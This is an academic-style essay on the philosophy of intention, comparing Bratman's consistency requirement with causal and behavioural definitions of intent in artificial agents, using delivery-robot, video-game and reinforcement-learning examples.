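Some philosophers, including Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, have held that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. It sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go." Grice treated an intention as a kind of willing combined with the belief that, as a result, one will do the thing. This requirement would explain why intentions have to be consistent, since beliefs have to be. It would also lead more directly to Bratman's answer about the video games, because a player with a 0.3 chance of hitting each target doesn't believe he will hit either.

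Bratman's counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home. He knows that once he is on his bike he goes into "automatic pilot" and may well forget, so he doesn't believe that he will stop, even though he plans to.

Under a weaker condition, which would require only that the agent think success more likely than not, an agent could rationally intend each of two things but not both together. Suppose you have a 0.6 chance of finishing a report today and, independently, a 0.6 chance of repairing your bicycle. You could rationally intend to do each, but not both, because your chance of doing both is only 0.36. Bratman thinks this defeats the purpose of intentions, which is to fit into larger plans. He requires only that, other things being equal, a rational agent's intentions not conflict with its beliefs. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi attribute to Rao and Georgeff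 a similar rule for artificial agents, that an agent's goals may go beyond its beliefs but may not contradict them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require only a positive probability, because their definition has to explain why an agent acted, and a small chance of something valuable can be a good reason to act. The video-game player pays 2 to play both games and has a 0.6 chance of a prize. He believes he has a fair chance of getting the prize, but not that he will get it. Under the strong belief condition, he would therefore be paying to play without intending to win anything.

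Requiring a positive chance for each outcome is still weaker than what Bratman requires, because the player can win either game but not both. We could also require that all the outcomes in a minimal set occur together in at least one setting. If the model has a variable for the prize, this excludes the pair of wins and leaves the prize, so compared with not playing, the player intends only to win the prize, which is one of the descriptions Bratman suggests. However, when we compare playing both games with playing only game 1, winning game 2 is a minimal set by itself and meets the requirement. To exclude it too, the requirement would have to apply across different comparisons. That would be a mistake for a definition of aims, because the player did add game 2 in order to win it.

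### Is a policy already a commitment?

A defender of the causal definitions could reply that these definitions don't need a separate notion of commitment, because an agent that adopts a policy has already fixed its later choices.

A policy does have one advantage over a partial plan. Van Zee and colleagues describe a version of Bobby that can afford either food or cleaning equipment but not both. In their logic, Bobby may still intend to buy both, because an agent can assume that the conditions for its actions will hold unless it believes otherwise. If the only way to get enough money is to rob a bank between the two purchases, the two intentions can imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even if it would much rather not. A policy would have to include the robbery explicitly, and the robbery's disutility would count against the policy.

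The same completeness makes a policy a poor model of planning, because it leaves the agent nothing to work out. Someone who intends to cook dinner at six still has to decide what to buy and when, and the intention prompts her to think about it.

A policy also does not resist revision. An agent that reconsidered at every junction and always reached the same conclusion would follow the same policy as one that decided once. The difference matters if deliberating lowers the agent's payoff. If a robot lost 0.1 each time it compared the two identical main roads, doing so at each of 20 junctions would reduce the value of its trip from 8.2 to 6.2. If the model included deliberation as an action, the best policy would be to settle early. But the policy would still cover only observations that the model includes. When something unforeseen happens, like the open bridge on Bobby's way to the shop, nothing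 in the old policy determines how much of it to keep.

Revision also affects the guaranteed-outcome test. Suppose the delivery robot has to charge its battery in the morning, which lowers its utility by 1, and chooses its route in the afternoon. Charging and then taking the main road has a utility of 7.2. If it drives without charging, it always breaks down before delivering the parcel or waking anyone, which lowers its utility by 20. To find out why it charged the battery, we imagine that it didn't, but then we must also decide what it does in the afternoon.

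| What we guarantee if it does not charge | Value if it drives anyway | Value if it stays at home instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | 0 |
| Delivery, as under its actual plan | −11 | 9 |
| No breakdown | 8.2 | 0 |

If we hold the afternoon choice fixed, the only minimal set is avoiding a breakdown, so the robot doesn't intend to deliver the parcel. If we instead assume the robot would have changed its mind and stayed at home, the only minimal set is delivery, which better explains why it charged the battery. Ward and colleagues can avoid the problem by treating the whole day as one decision and comparing the plan with doing nothing. That works for an agent that chooses everything in the morning, but not for one that chooses again in the afternoon.

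### Before the agent acts

Suppose on Monday Alice decides to water her plants on Thursday. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't cover intentions for the future, but we can still apply their test to the policy she has adopted to identify the purpose of the watering.

It doesn't show whether Alice has decided. A neighbour with the same beliefs and values, who hasn't yet thought about Thursday, would also water when the day came. But because Alice has decided, she turns down an invitation for Thursday and mends the hose beforehand. To represent this, a causal model would need a variable for her decision on Monday, with arrows to her later choices. Like the forecast in the heater example, this variable would not create a loop.

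*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) suggests what such a variable might contain. It defines an intention in an artificial agent as a standing commitment with a target, a priority, a set of permitted behaviours, and conditions for keeping and ending it. The agent separately computes how strongly the commitment motivates action now. When this value is zero, the intention is dormant but still in force, as Alice's would be from Monday until Thursday. The definition lists the parts of a commitment but does not specify how long a rational agent should keep one, so it would need something like Cohen and Levesque's conditions.

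### Intending without planning

Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent can have intentions even if it can't plan. They consider *model-free* reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward and have no model of how the world will respond. After training, such a program looks up its action for each situation.

Ashton and Franklin compare this to the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists call System 1, but warn that psychologists dispute the theory behind that label. People do many things out of habit and still do them intentionally. The law provides some support for this. Someone who commits a crime while asleep may have a complete defence, but someone who kills after losing control under provocation has only a partial one, although neither deliberated. Duff's definition of acting with an intention requires the agent to want the outcome,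 believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief, but it doesn't mention planning.

The belief is the difficult part. Suppose a model-free delivery robot has learned values of 8.2 for the main road, 5.9 for the side road and 0 for staying. It takes the main road, as the original robot does. But it has stored only these totals, not how much delivering the parcel adds to the 8.2 or how much waking the neighbour subtracts. Nothing in it corresponds to the belief that the main road leads to delivery, so we can't apply the subjective definition directly.

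The behavioural definition gives different results depending on whether the robot is still learning. If we guarantee delivery today, the trained robot still takes the main road, so it appears not to intend delivery. If we let it continue learning while parcels arrive regardless, it will sometimes try staying at home, its stored value for staying will rise from 0 towards 9, and eventually it will stay. Guaranteeing that the neighbour wakes would never have this effect. So the learning process responds to delivery as an aim, which fits the view in *Discovering Agents* that the agent is often the training process and not the finished program.

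This is enough to explain the robot's route by what the route achieves, without any planning, but it is not commitment. The finished robot keeps to the main road very reliably, yet it would keep driving after someone told it that the parcel had arrived, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent would stop. Its habit also doesn't lead it to look for means or rule out conflicting plans. Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who allows habitual actions to be intentional if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. For example, a commuter who now walks to work without thinking about it once decided to go that way. The robot never made such a decision, although the engineers who rewarded it for deliveries did.
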